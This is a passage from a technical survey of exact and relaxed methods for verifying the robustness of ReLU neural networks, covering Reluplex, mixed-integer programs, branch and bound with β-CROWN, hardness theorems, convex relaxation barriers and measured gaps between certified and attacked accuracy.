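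1. The simplex procedure finds values that satisfy all the linear constraints.
2. If every ReLU happens to obey its rule, these values are a counterexample and the search ends.
3. Otherwise, the solver picks a ReLU that breaks the rule, changes z or y to repair it, and restores any linear constraint that the change has upset.
4. If the same ReLU needs repair too often, the solver splits the question into two, one with the ReLU on and one with it off.

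In the example, a counterexample needs h1 + h2 ≥ 2.5. The simplex procedure might propose x1 = x2 = 0 with h1 = h2 = 1.25, although both ReLUs should output 0 for that input. Raising x1 + x2 to 1.25 repairs the first ReLU, but repairing the second as well would require x1 = 1.25, which is outside the square. After enough failed repairs, the solver splits the problem into two cases, one with the first ReLU on and one with it off. With it off, h2 alone would have to reach 2.5, but h2 cannot exceed 2, so that case contains no counterexample.

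With this lazy treatment, the solver never splits ReLUs that cause no trouble. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, keeps the same core but also tightens the neurons' ranges by bound propagation, which makes some ReLUs stable before the search starts. It can also divide a question among several processors.

NeuralSAT borrows more from general satisfiability solvers. Its developers' description, reproduced in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), centres on conflict-driven clause learning. When a combination of on and off choices turns out to be impossible, such a solver identifies the choices that caused the conflict and records a rule that excludes that combination from the rest of the search.

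### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers for such programs have existed for decades, so the verifier only has to write the network in the right form. In the encoding that Vincent Tjeng, Kai Xiao and Russ Tedrake used in 2017, each unstable ReLU with an input z between l and u receives a variable a that is either 0 or 1:

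y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ u·a

y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 1, the last line becomes y ≤ z, which together with the second line forces y = z. If a = 0, the third line forces y = 0, and the second requires z ≤ 0. The four lines therefore describe the ReLU exactly, and stable neurons do not need the variable a.

The solver first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. The constraints then allow y to rise to the top side of the triangle, so the first margin bound in the example is again −0.5. Next, the solver picks a variable with a fractional value and solves the program once with it set to 0 and once with it set to 1.

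The values of l and u do not change the final answer as long as they are valid, but they affect how long the solver takes to reach it. If the bounds on both ReLU inputs in the example were −10 and 10 instead of −2 and 2, the solver's first margin bound would be −8.5, and it would have to work through all four combinations of on and off. Bounds that are too wide can also make a stable neuron look unstable, and each such neuron adds a variable.

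Mixed-integer solvers also help with smaller parts of a question. In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) allowed one 80% of the time budget to tighten the ranges of hidden neurons in small fully connected MNIST networks. This helped, but they found the approach impractical for larger networks. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which grew out of their work, still uses a mixed-integer formulation for smaller networks, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

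### Branch and bound

Mixed-integer solvers use branch and bound internally. A specialised verifier does the splitting itself and computes the bounds with one of the fast methods for neural networks. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic algorithm as a queue of subproblems. The verifier takes a subproblem from the queue and computes a lower bound on its margin. If the bound is positive, the verifier closes the subproblem. If not, it splits an unstable neuron and adds the two resulting subproblems to the queue. If the queue becomes empty, the network is robust.

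With the triangle relaxation, the example at ε = 1 goes like this:

| Subproblem | Bound on h1 + h2 | Margin bound | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole square | x1 + 2 ≤ 3 | −0.5 | split on x1 + x2 |
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 ≤ 2 | 0.5 | closed |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 ≤ 3 | −0.5 | split on x1 − x2 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 ≤ 2 | 0.5 | closed |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 ≤ 2 | 0.5 | closed |

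The three closed cases cover the whole square and prove what the relaxation alone could not. The proof works for every ε below 1.25, because each case gives a bound of 2.5 − 2ε. At ε = 1.3, the case with both neurons on has a minimum of −0.1. No relaxation is left in that case, so a real input, such as x1 = 1.3 and x2 = 0, attains this minimum, and the verifier can return it as a counterexample.

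This only works if the bounding method becomes exact once all the neurons are fixed. Interval propagation does not become exact. It still returns −1.5 with both neurons on, so splitting neurons would never let it finish the example.

A verifier can also split the input region, which narrows the range of every neuron at once. In the example, cutting the square at x1 = 0 gives a margin bound of 1.17 on the left half, which verifies it, but −0.17 on the right. Cutting the right half at x1 = 0.5 gives bounds of 0.7 and 0.1, so three boxes suffice. Cutting along x2 takes four boxes because neither half can be verified after the first cut. With two inputs, the choice of which to cut hardly matters, but a small colour photograph has 3,072 inputs, and narrowing one changes very little. Verifiers therefore use input splitting mainly for networks with few inputs. PyRAT, one of the tools in the 2025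 competition, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, and CORA splits both at the same time.

### How beta-CROWN handles a split

Linear programs can include the condition that defines a case, such as x1 + x2 ≤ 0, but solving thousands of them is slow. CROWN is much faster and can use the exact line for a neuron that the verifier has fixed, but it still minimises over the whole perturbation set, including inputs outside the case. This does not affect the example because the worst input for each case happens to lie inside that case.

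Suppose instead that a backward pass for the case x1 + x2 ≤ 0 had ended with

margin ≥ 1 − x1 − 0.5·x2.

On the square, the right side is smallest at x1 = x2 = 1, where it equals −0.5. But x1 + x2 is 2 at that point, so the point lies outside the case. β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, adds β·(x1 + x2) to the right side, where β is any number that is not negative. Inside the case this term is never positive, so the result is still a valid lower bound. Its minimum over the square is

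1 − |1 − β| − |0.5 − β|.

With β = 0, the bound is the old one, −0.5. Any β between 0.5 and 1 gives 0.5, which is the exact minimum over the half of the square that the case covers. With β = 2, the bound is −1.5, which is valid but looser than the old bound.

The split neurons may be in any layer of a deep network. When the backward pass reaches a neuron that the verifier has fixed as off, β-CROWN adds that neuron's β to the coefficient of its input z, and for a neuron fixed as on it subtracts β. The pass then continues to the network's input as usual, and takes about as much computation as CROWN. β-CROWN tunes the multipliers β and the slopes α together by gradient steps, of which Wang and colleagues used 20. They proved that with the best α and β the bound equals that of the linear program with the same neuron ranges. If the verifier also tunes the ranges, its bound can be tighter than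 that linear program's.

The multipliers also make the method complete. Some combinations of splits are impossible for any input. For example, if two ReLUs receive x1 + x2 and x1 + x2 − 1, the first cannot be off while the second is on. Plain CROWN does not detect such contradictions, and an earlier verifier built on it had to call a linear-programming solver to find them. In β-CROWN, the bound for an impossible combination rises without limit as the multipliers grow, so the verifier eventually rules it out. In practice, according to Wang and colleagues, most runs finish or time out before every unstable neuron has been split.

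### Thousands of cases at once

The subproblems of one question share the same weight matrices and differ only in their splits and multipliers, so a graphics processor can bound many of them in a single batch. On one card with 24 GB of memory, Wang and colleagues processed up to 4,096 subproblems together for their smaller CIFAR-10 networks, but only 8 for a residual network. On a network they call Deep, a question needed 41 branches on average with either type of processor. It took 5.7 seconds with the graphics processor and 47 seconds with a single CPU core.

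The number of branches depends heavily on which neuron the verifier splits next. A common rule, BaBSR, quickly estimates how much splitting each unstable neuron would improve the bound, and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses these estimates to shortlist neurons, then computes the bounds that result from splitting each one and picks the neuron that improves them most. On the Deep network, β-CROWN needed 205 branches with BaBSR and 41 with FSB, but the average time fell only from 6.1 to 5.7 seconds. On Base, a harder network, FSB cut the time from 226 to 118 seconds.

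Ren and colleagues' verifier, BMiner, saves work by skipping intermediate subproblems. They recorded how α,β-CROWN's bounds change along each path of successive splits. On four of five networks, the bound never fell along at least 97% of the paths. On the fifth, a deeper MNIST network, it never fell along 72%. A bound can fall after a split because the verifier chooses the slopes anew for each subproblem. BMiner therefore estimates from the rate of improvement how many splits a path will need, makes them all at once, and backs up if it has gone too far. The faster of its two versions reduced the average time by 17% to 29% compared with α,β-CROWN, but took up to 17% longer on individual questions where the estimate was poor.

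### Cutting planes and clipping

A cutting plane is an inequality that every real input satisfies but that removes part of the relaxation. The joint inequality for the example, h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1, can serve as one, and a verifier that adds it to the triangle relaxation needs no split at ε = 1. GCP-CROWN adds cutting planes to bound propagation using additional multipliers, much as β-CROWN does with splits. It can take the inequalities from a mixed-integer solver, which produces them as a by-product of its search.

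BICCOS derives its cutting planes from the verifier's own tree. If the verifier has ruled out the case where neuron A is on and neuron B is off, any remaining counterexample must satisfy the linear inequality a_A ≤ a_B, where each variable is 1 if its neuron is on and 0 if it is off. This inequality can tighten the bounds in other branches, even if the verifier has not yet split either neuron there. The method is similar to NeuralSAT's clause learning.

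Clip-and-Verify, the method of Zhou and colleagues that tightens the ranges of hidden neurons, gets its constraints from the same search. The linear bounds from the backward pass turn each split on a hidden neuron into a condition on the input that every input in that branch must satisfy. These conditions accumulate as the tree grows deeper. With a single condition, the verifier finds the tightest range for a neuron by choosing one multiplier, as in the β example above. The bound is a piecewise linear function of β, with kinks at 0.5 and 1 in that example, so the verifier only has to sort the kinks and find where the function stops rising. With several conditions, it adjusts one multiplier at a time, and in large networks it does so only for the neurons that seem most important.

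Cutting planes and clipping can prove more together than either does alone. On CIFAR-10 questions from the 2022 competition, at most 29 of which could be proved, Zhou and colleagues report 20 proofs with β-CROWN, 22 with clipping, 25 with BICCOS (cutting planes) and 27 with the two combined. All four runs used the same hardware.

### Why the tree can explode

The number of cases can double with each unstable neuron, so even a fast verifier cannot check them all. On the Base network, β-CROWN with BaBSR examined about 2,250 branches per second. At that rate, checking every combination of just 40 unstable neurons would take about 15 years. Real trees are usually much smaller, because once a case is settled after, say, ten splits, the verifier can skip all combinations of the remaining neurons in that case. Ren and colleagues list trees of 163 to 2,535 subproblems for networks with hundreds or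 thousands of ReLUs.

Tighter bounds close cases nearer the top of the tree. In the example, a joint relaxation needs no split and the triangle needs two. But a tighter bound takes more computation at every subproblem, which is worthwhile only if it removes enough of them. Verifiers often do better with a looser bound. Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN on the Base network with a verifier that used the same splitting rule but a tighter relaxation than the triangle. That verifier processed about 31 branches per second, compared with 2,250 for β-CROWN. It left 7% of the questions unsolved after an hour and took 382 seconds on average, while β-CROWN left 6% unsolved and took 226 seconds. The figures for the other verifier came from its own developers, so some of the difference may be due to hardware. Wang and colleagues also usually leave the ranges of the other hidden neurons unchanged after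 a split, because tightening them would add work at every subproblem.

Clip-and-Verify does update them, but how much this helps depends on the problem. Zhou and colleagues tested it with input splitting on three sets of questions, covering the stability of controllers, aircraft collision avoidance and networks used inside computer systems. The figures below are totals for each set, and the times include only questions that the verifier proved.

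| Question set | No clipping | Clipping the input box | Clipping each neuron's range as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers (lsnc) | 142 million subproblems, 115 s | 66 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| Aircraft (acasxu) | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| Computer systems (nn4sys) | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

On the controllers, the tightest version eliminated nearly all the subproblems but reduced the running time by only about a quarter. On the computer-systems networks, it had the smallest tree but was the slowest of the three. In each set, the two versions of clipping proved the same number of properties. The times without clipping appear to come from the 2024 competition, so comparing the last two columns is fairer.

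### What a timeout means

Users usually set a time limit rather than wait for the worst case, and a verifier that reaches the limit returns no verdict. In the competition, Ladner and colleagues give a timeout zero points, the same as a crash. The lowest bound among the open subproblems is still a proven lower bound on the margin, but it may be no better than the bound at the start. In the example, a verifier that stopped after the first split would have proved half of the square safe, but its overall bound would still be −0.5.

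A timeout is also poor evidence about whether the network is robust. Ren and colleagues gave several verifiers 1,000 seconds for each of 500 questions. α,β-CROWN proved 364, found counterexamples for 7 and left 129 open. Oliva, a verifier that searches first where a counterexample seems likely, found 44 counterexamples, so the network was not robust in at least 37 of the 129 open questions. BMiner proved 373 questions, so the network was robust in at least 9 of the others.

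A verifier's average running time can depend heavily on the time limit. β-CROWN averaged 118 seconds per question on the Base network, including three questions out of a hundred that ran for the full hour. If these count as 3,600 seconds each, they contribute 108 of the 118 seconds, and the other questions averaged about ten seconds.

When a verifier times out, more time or a better method may still settle the question. Zhou and colleagues tried to prove that a neural controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable over a large range of states. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN had no answer after three days. Clipping the input box produced a proof after 58 hours and 2.6 billion subproblems, and clipping the neurons' ranges as well reduced this to 22 hours and 1.1 billion subproblems.

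## What theorems say about the limits of tightness

If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, every exact verifier must be slow on some networks, so better programming cannot eliminate timeouts. Whole families of relaxations, by contrast, stay loose on some networks even with unlimited computing time.

### Why exact verification is hard

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017, in the paper that introduced Reluplex, that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. In verification the solution is a counterexample, which can be checked by running the network once. An algorithm counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast algorithm for any of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.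 Nobody has found such an algorithm in more than fifty years, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Such proofs translate a known hard problem into a network. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a compact translation of a logic puzzle. The puzzle is a list of m clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Each variable becomes a network input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and "not C" has the value 1 − C. For a clause whose three parts have the values p, q and r, the network computes

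⅔·[ReLU(p − ½) + ReLU(q − ½) + ReLU(r − ½)] − ReLU((p + q + r)/3 − ⅓)

and adds up the results for all clauses. If k of the three parts are true, with k at least 1, the first three units contribute k/3 and the last one subtracts (k − 1)/3, which leaves ⅓. If none is true, the clause contributes 0. Inputs between 0 and 1 don't help, because rounding them all to 0 or 1 never lowers the output.

The largest output is therefore m/3 if the puzzle has a solution and at most (m − 1)/3 if it has none. The correct class is given a constant score of m/3 − 1/6, and the other class is scored by the output above. The inputs fill an ℓ∞ ball of radius ½, and the network is robust on that ball exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A complete verifier that was always fast could therefore quickly determine whether any such puzzle has a solution.

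Verifying very small networks can be just as hard. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves hardness for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. According to that paper, Katz's proof also needed only one hidden layer, but more outputs than inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves hardness for networks with a single input and unlimited depth, and *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) does so for a single input and only four units per layer. Even with one input, a deep network can create many linear pieces by folding the input's range repeatedly. For example, the function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it thirty times in a row produces about a billion linear pieces.

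Approximate answers are no easier in general. Soltanalian uses Johan Håstad's result that it is NP-hard to distinguish solvable puzzles from puzzles in which no choice satisfies more than 90% of the clauses. The largest output is m/3 for the solvable puzzles and at most 0.3·m for the others. A fast method whose upper bound was always within 10% of the true maximum could distinguish the two kinds of puzzle, since 1.1 × 0.3·m is less than m/3. So unless NP-complete problems have fast algorithms, every fast method gives an upper bound more than 10% too high on some of these networks.

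Allowing a larger approximation factor doesn't help either. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* shows that even deciding whether a certain kind of network, which outputs 0 at the origin, ever outputs a positive number is hard. An upper bound within any fixed factor of the true maximum would settle that, because it would be zero exactly when the maximum is zero.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) studies networks applied repeatedly to their own output. If the number of rounds has no limit, approximating the worst output to within a quarter is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can do it for every network.

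### The barrier for relaxing one ReLU at a time

The convex barrier is a more specific limit that doesn't depend on any assumption about fast algorithms. In the first example at ε = 1, the triangles allowed both neurons to output 1.5 at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. Any convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU from (−2, 0) to (2, 2) also allows this output, because it must contain the line segment between those two endpoints, which passes through (1, 1.5). A method that relaxes the two neurons separately therefore cannot improve on the triangles' margin bound of −0.5.

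Salman and colleagues proved in general that, for given neuron ranges, no method that relaxes each ReLU separately can beat the linear program built from triangles. They also proved that the same limit applies to a method that keeps the exact ReLUs. This method attaches a multiplier to each of the network's equations, much as β-CROWN does with splits, and minimises the margin plus the sum of each multiplier times the amount by which its equation fails. Any choice of multipliers gives a valid lower bound, and the best of these bounds equals the linear program's. The result also covers sigmoid, tanh and several other functions, with each function's tightest convex relaxation in place of the triangle.

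### No network for the maximum has exact triangle bounds

The looseness depends on how a network computes its function, so a different network for the same function might have tighter bounds. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, showed that this can fail for a function as simple as the larger of two numbers. The obvious network is

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

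If x and y lie between 0 and 1, the input to the ReLU ranges from −1 to 1 and the triangle's upper side is (x − y + 1)/2. The upper bound on max(x, y) is then (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, although max(x, y) never exceeds 1. The exact bound is easy to find because max(x, y) grows with both inputs, so its largest value is at the upper corner.

They proved that every finite ReLU network that computes this function has inexact triangle bounds on some box of inputs. The proof has three steps:

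1. A finite network has finitely many linear pieces. Somewhere on the diagonal x = y there is a point with a neighbourhood so small that each ReLU either never switches there or switches exactly on the diagonal.
2. Within that neighbourhood, one can merge all the switching ReLUs into a single ReLU(x − y) plus a linear term without loosening the triangle bounds.
3. The only network of that form that computes the maximum is y + ReLU(x − y), and its bounds are inexact.

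Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also treat one neuron at a time, but they obtain exact bounds for this network. The barrier applies only to methods that relax a neuron's output using only its weighted sum, here x − y, and their method uses each input separately. On the unit square, this gives ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, and adding y to both sides gives the exact bound of 1. Methods that use only the weighted sum cannot derive this inequality, because x − y is 0 at both (0, 0) and (1, 1), while 1 − y is 1 at the first point and 0 at the second.

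They also proved that the difference between the two relaxations can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. For example, suppose a neuron adds n inputs, each between −1 and 1. If half are 1 and half are −1, the sum and the true output are both 0. The triangle allows any output up to n/2, while the relaxation over separate inputs allows only 0 because the point is a corner of the input box.

### A network that defeats every layerwise relaxation

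Joint relaxations also overcome the barrier, and they solve the first example exactly. Mao and colleagues asked whether such relaxations would always succeed with unlimited computing time. They considered the tightest possible layer-by-layer relaxation, which takes all the neurons of a layer together and uses the smallest convex set that contains every possible combination of their inputs and outputs.

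Their counterexample has two inputs, x1 and x2, between −1 and 1. The first layer is

u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5)

u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5)

and the output is f = |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|. Two further ReLUs compute each absolute value, since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t).

The true minimum of f is 1. When u1 and u2 are both positive, they add up to −2·x1 − 1, which is at most 1, so f = 2 − u1 − u2 is at least 1. When one of them is zero, its term already contributes 1.

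The relaxation cannot find this minimum. The input (−1, −1) gives u = (2, 0), and (−1, 1) gives u = (0, 2). A convex set that contains both points also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where f = 0. No input produces (1, 1), but the relaxation of the second layer uses only u1 and u2, not x, so it cannot exclude the point. Every layerwise relaxation therefore returns a lower bound of at most 0. If a classifier's margin were f − 0.5, its minimum margin would be 0.5, but no layerwise relaxation could prove the classifier robust.

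Mao and colleagues use this construction to show that the error can exceed any given number. This alone means little, because multiplying the weights of the last layer can also enlarge the error. They therefore also consider the ratio of the computed output range's width to the true range's width, which such scaling does not change. They prove that this ratio can also be arbitrarily large, using a network whose second part stays close to zero on every value the first part can reach and rises elsewhere in the convex set.

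Relaxing several layers together does not fully solve the problem. A joint relaxation of all the layers is exact, but computing it amounts to solving the original verification question. Mao and colleagues proved that relaxing any fixed share of the layers below 100% together can fail, again with arbitrarily large errors. Their counterexample starts with a network of five layers, counting weighted sums and ReLUs separately, and inserts layers that copy their inputs. With 55 copying layers in the middle, the network has 60 layers, and a relaxation that takes 54 consecutive layers (90%) at a time never covers the first and last parts together. The theorem rules out a guarantee for all networks, but it has little bearing on how any particular method performs on ordinary networks, because a practical verifier could delete the copying layers. The result extends to sigmoid and tanh, and Mao and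 colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

### Two ways to recover exact bounds

One way is to rewrite the network. In the counterexample f really ranges from 1 to 2, so the output

1 + ReLU(f − 1) − ReLU(f − 2)

is equal to f for every real input. A joint relaxation of the two added ReLUs keeps their difference between 0 and 1, so the computed range is exactly 1 to 2. Mao and colleagues prove that this works for any ReLU network, but they note that it is not practical, because one needs the exact range to build the extra neurons. Their interest is in what networks can express. For every piecewise linear function and every convex input set bounded by flat faces, some network computes the function and has exact layerwise bounds.

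They contrast this with the theorem about the maximum of two numbers, but the two results use different standards. Baader and colleagues require a single network to have exact bounds on every box, whereas Mao and colleagues choose the network after fixing the input set. If the network can be chosen for the input set, even interval propagation is enough for exact bounds. On the unit square, interval propagation bounds g = y + ReLU(x − y) between 0 and 2. Replacing the output with 1 − ReLU(1 − g) gives the same value for every input in the square and narrows the interval to exactly 0 to 1. For the maximum, though, the contrast holds by either standard, because relaxing ReLU(x − y) jointly over both inputs is exact on every box.

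The other way is to divide the input set. If every layer maps each piece to a convex set, the tightest layerwise relaxation is exact on each piece. In the counterexample, splitting on the signs of the two weighted sums in the first layer gives four pieces with minimum outputs of 1, 1, 1 and 2, the smallest of which is the true minimum. Branch and bound does the same with triangle relaxations, but it may need many more pieces. To find the exact range of the largest of d numbers, it has to go through 2^(d − 1) cases, more than half a million for twenty numbers, while the joint relaxation needs no split. Mao and colleagues take this as a reason to try joint relaxations inside branch and bound. However, each case then generally takes longer, and in practice branch and bound has often worked better with looser bounds that are faster to compute.

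### What intervals can express

One of the most encouraging theorems is about interval propagation, which gives the loosest bounds of all these methods. Maximilian Baader, Matthew Mirman and Martin Vechev proved in 2020 that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region, and any tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds within that tolerance of the function's true range on every input box. They point out that the same then holds for every tighter relaxation.

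Mirman and others showed in 2022 that no ReLU network computes the absolute value of x with exact interval bounds. For example, in the obvious network, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, interval analysis bounds each term separately by 1 and gives an upper bound of 2, although the true maximum is 1. The triangle relaxation is exact here because its upper bounds on the two terms, (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, add up to 1.

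The table lists the piecewise linear functions for which some network has exact bounds on every box.

| Relaxation | Functions of one input | Maximum of two inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | those that only rise or only fall, but not the absolute value | no |
| Triangle | also all convex functions; the rest were an open question in 2023 | no |
| All neurons of a layer jointly | all | yes |

Baader and colleagues also found that the triangle relaxation gives exact bounds for more of the networks that compute the same function. A convex function of one input with n linear pieces has n − 1 kinks, and a network can compute it with one ReLU at each kink, facing left or right. The triangle bounds are exact for all 2^(n − 1) combinations. With a fixed lower line of slope 0, as in a simple version of DeepPoly, only one network of this type has exact bounds.

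### Worst cases and trained networks

All these theorems concern either the worst case or the existence of some network. The networks people train rarely encode logic puzzles, and exact verifiers do settle many questions about them. The hardness results explain why no verifier is guaranteed to finish in reasonable time on every network, but they can't be used to predict how long a verifier will take on a given network.

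Exact verification can remain hard when a network's weights are slightly random, so the difficulty does not come from fine tuning. Soltanalian showed this by adding random noise to every weight and constant, with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 where the weights themselves are at most 1. For the puzzles used in the proof, the gap between robust and non-robust networks grows with the number of clauses. The combined effect of the noise also grows but stays smaller, and with 64 clauses it changes the answer less than 0.04% of the time. Therefore, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for all problems in NP, no exact verifier can be fast on average over the noise for every starting network. However, an adversary still chooses the starting network, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

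The barrier theorems prove that triangle bounds are sometimes inexact, but they don't establish how loose the bounds are, and an inexact bound can still be tight enough to prove robustness. The looseness depends on the network's weights, as in Tang's examples, so it has to be measured, as Salman and colleagues did in a large experiment. The theorems also don't apply to guarantees based on random noise, which have their own limits in high dimension.

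The positive results are equally hard to apply. If images of different classes always differ by more than twice the permitted perturbation, some continuous function classifies them all robustly. By the 2020 theorem, there is a network close to that function whose robustness even interval analysis can prove. Loose bounds are therefore avoidable in principle, but the theorem does not guarantee that training on a limited number of images will find such a network.

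## Measured gaps between bounds, exact answers and attacks

Salman and colleagues proved that no method that relaxes one ReLU at a time can give tighter bounds than the linear program built from triangle relaxations. They then measured how tight that program's bounds are. Fast verifiers only approximate the program, so their bounds could be loose because of the approximation or because of the triangles themselves. If the triangles were nearly exact, a better approximation would be enough to make the bounds tight.

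"A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks" solved the relaxation's linear program exactly. Working layer by layer, it solved two smaller linear programs for every hidden neuron to find the tightest range the relaxation allows. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes.

### The best triangle bound against the exact answer

The main comparison used small MNIST digit classifiers with either one hidden layer of 500 neurons or two of 100. Some were trained normally, some adversarially, and some with certified training, which includes a computed worst-case bound in the loss. Salman and colleagues also ran Eric Wong and Zico Kolter's 2018 method, a fast backward method that works much like CROWN. The mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake provided the true answer, with a time limit of one hour, and the attack was PGD,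 a standard gradient search. The table shows Salman and colleagues' error rates converted to certified and attacked accuracy.

| Training and hidden layers | ε | Fast method | Full linear program | Mixed-integer verifier | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2 × 100 | 0.03 | 24.2% | 34.3% | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| Adversarial, 2 × 100 | 0.1 | 28.7% | 38.4% | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| Adversarial, 1 × 500 | 0.1 | 32.5% | 39.9% | 69.2% | 88.5% |
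| Certified, 2 × 100 | 0.1 | 81.7% | 82.8% | 85.6% | 86.6% |
| Certified, 2 × 100 | 0.2 | 58.3% | 62.5% | 63.7% | 66.2% |
| Certified, 2 × 100 | 0.3 | 33.2% | 39.8% | 40.2% | 42.7% |

Salman and colleagues compared the full linear program with the fast method and an attack in seven tests on networks with ordinary or adversarial training. Solving the program exactly closed between 3% and 36% of the gap between the fast method and the attack. On the adversarially trained network with two hidden layers, the share of inputs it certified was about ten percentage points higher than with the fast method, but 46 points lower than the share that withstood the attack.

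Much of the remaining gap came from loose bounds. On the same network, the mixed-integer verifier proved 65.6% of the images robust and ran out of time on another 18%, so the linear program failed on at least 27% of images that really were robust. Salman and colleagues list several possible causes, including errors that build up from layer to layer. Such errors can't explain why the linear program also missed at least 29% of the images on the network with one hidden layer, because that network's neurons take their inputs straight from the image and their ranges are exact. That loss comes from relaxing the 500 neurons separately.

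Certified radii were also measured on ten images from each dataset. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest adversarial change that PGD found was typically 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. The ratio was below 1.5 for MNIST networks with certified training, and between 1.5 and 2 for every CIFAR-10 network.

Salman and colleagues concluded that this whole class of methods faces an inherent barrier to tight verification. They added that the barrier may matter less in some applications, and that certified training can still produce networks on which the methods' bounds are accurate. The last two rows of the table show such networks, with the linear program close to the exact answer. Salman and colleagues gave these cases little weight because the networks were poor classifiers, with 16% ordinary error at ε = 0.2 and 39% at ε = 0.3.

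### Relaxations beyond the triangle

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues responded with their relaxation over a neuron's separate inputs, which the barrier theorem does not cover. They used it in a fast backward method, FastC2V, and a slower linear program, OptC2V. They compared each with its triangle-based counterpart on the first 1,000 test images. The table gives the share of images certified and the average time per image for five of their seven networks. The large convolutional network had certified training, the CIFAR-10 network had adversarial training, and the others had neither.

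| Network and ε | DeepPoly | FastC2V | Triangle program | OptC2V | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 × 100, 0.026 | 16.0%, 0.7 s | 27.9%, 8.7 s | 20.1%, 51 s | 42.9%, 137 s | 84.2% |
| MNIST, 9 × 200, 0.015 | 25.9%, 5.6 s | 39.2%, 57 s | 30.7%, 2,825 s | 52.8%, 3,451 s | 91.1% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, 0.12 | 16.2%, 0.9 s | 27.4%, 5.3 s | 24.2%, 23 s | 43.6%, 55 s | 74.6% |
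| MNIST, large convolutional, 0.3 | 65.2%, 7.4 s | 69.1%, 16 s | 74.3%, 25 s | 77.1%, 102 s | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, 2/255 | 35.9%, 2.8 s | 39.0%, 15 s | 37.3%, 38 s | 39.8%, 105 s | 48.2% |

FastC2V certified more images than the full triangle program on six of the seven networks and took less time on all seven. The gap between certified and attacked accuracy still remained large. OptC2V closed 23% to 46% of the gap between the triangle program's certified accuracy and the attacked accuracy, and took 1.2 to 4.1 times as long as the triangle program.

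kPoly, the verifier built on k-ReLU, relaxes several neurons together and gave results similar to OptC2V's. It certified 44.1% on the first network in the table and 50.6% on the second. OptC2V did better on five of the seven networks. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues took kPoly's counts from its developers' paper, so the running times are not comparable.

*PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) reported that its joint relaxation certified up to 14% more images than earlier work on ReLU networks. The gains were larger with smooth activations, up to 30% for sigmoid and 34% for tanh. More recent improvements on ReLU networks have been smaller. *SART* (2026) compares PRIMA with a new encoding of unstable neurons on five small MNIST networks. PRIMA certified 71 to 90 of 100 images per network, and the new method certified one to five more in 32% to 45% less time.

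Extra tightening can also take more time than it is worth. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, allowing more rounds of tightening increased the number of verified queries from 298 to 301 and the running time from 451 to 619 seconds. The number of verified queries did not change on four of the six networks.

Semidefinite relaxations can nearly close the gap between certification and attack results on very small networks. Maleki and Adibi tested one on two MNIST networks with 500 hidden neurons each. At ε = 0.1, it certified 88% of the images on both networks, while PGD attacks succeeded on 10% for one and 12% for the other. At most 2% of the images were neither certified nor successfully attacked. But certification took about five and a half hours per image on a six-core processor.

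For perturbations in ℓ2 balls, SDP-CROWN gets part of this benefit with much less computation. *SDP-CROWN* proves a √n improvement only for a special case, so it also measures the constant term of the linear bounds, averaged over the layers, and finds it tighter than α-CROWN's for every network and perturbation size tested. Chiu and colleagues keep the tilted shape of the ellipsoids and report that their gains over earlier methods grow to between 27% and 63.5% when all the methods use branch and bound.

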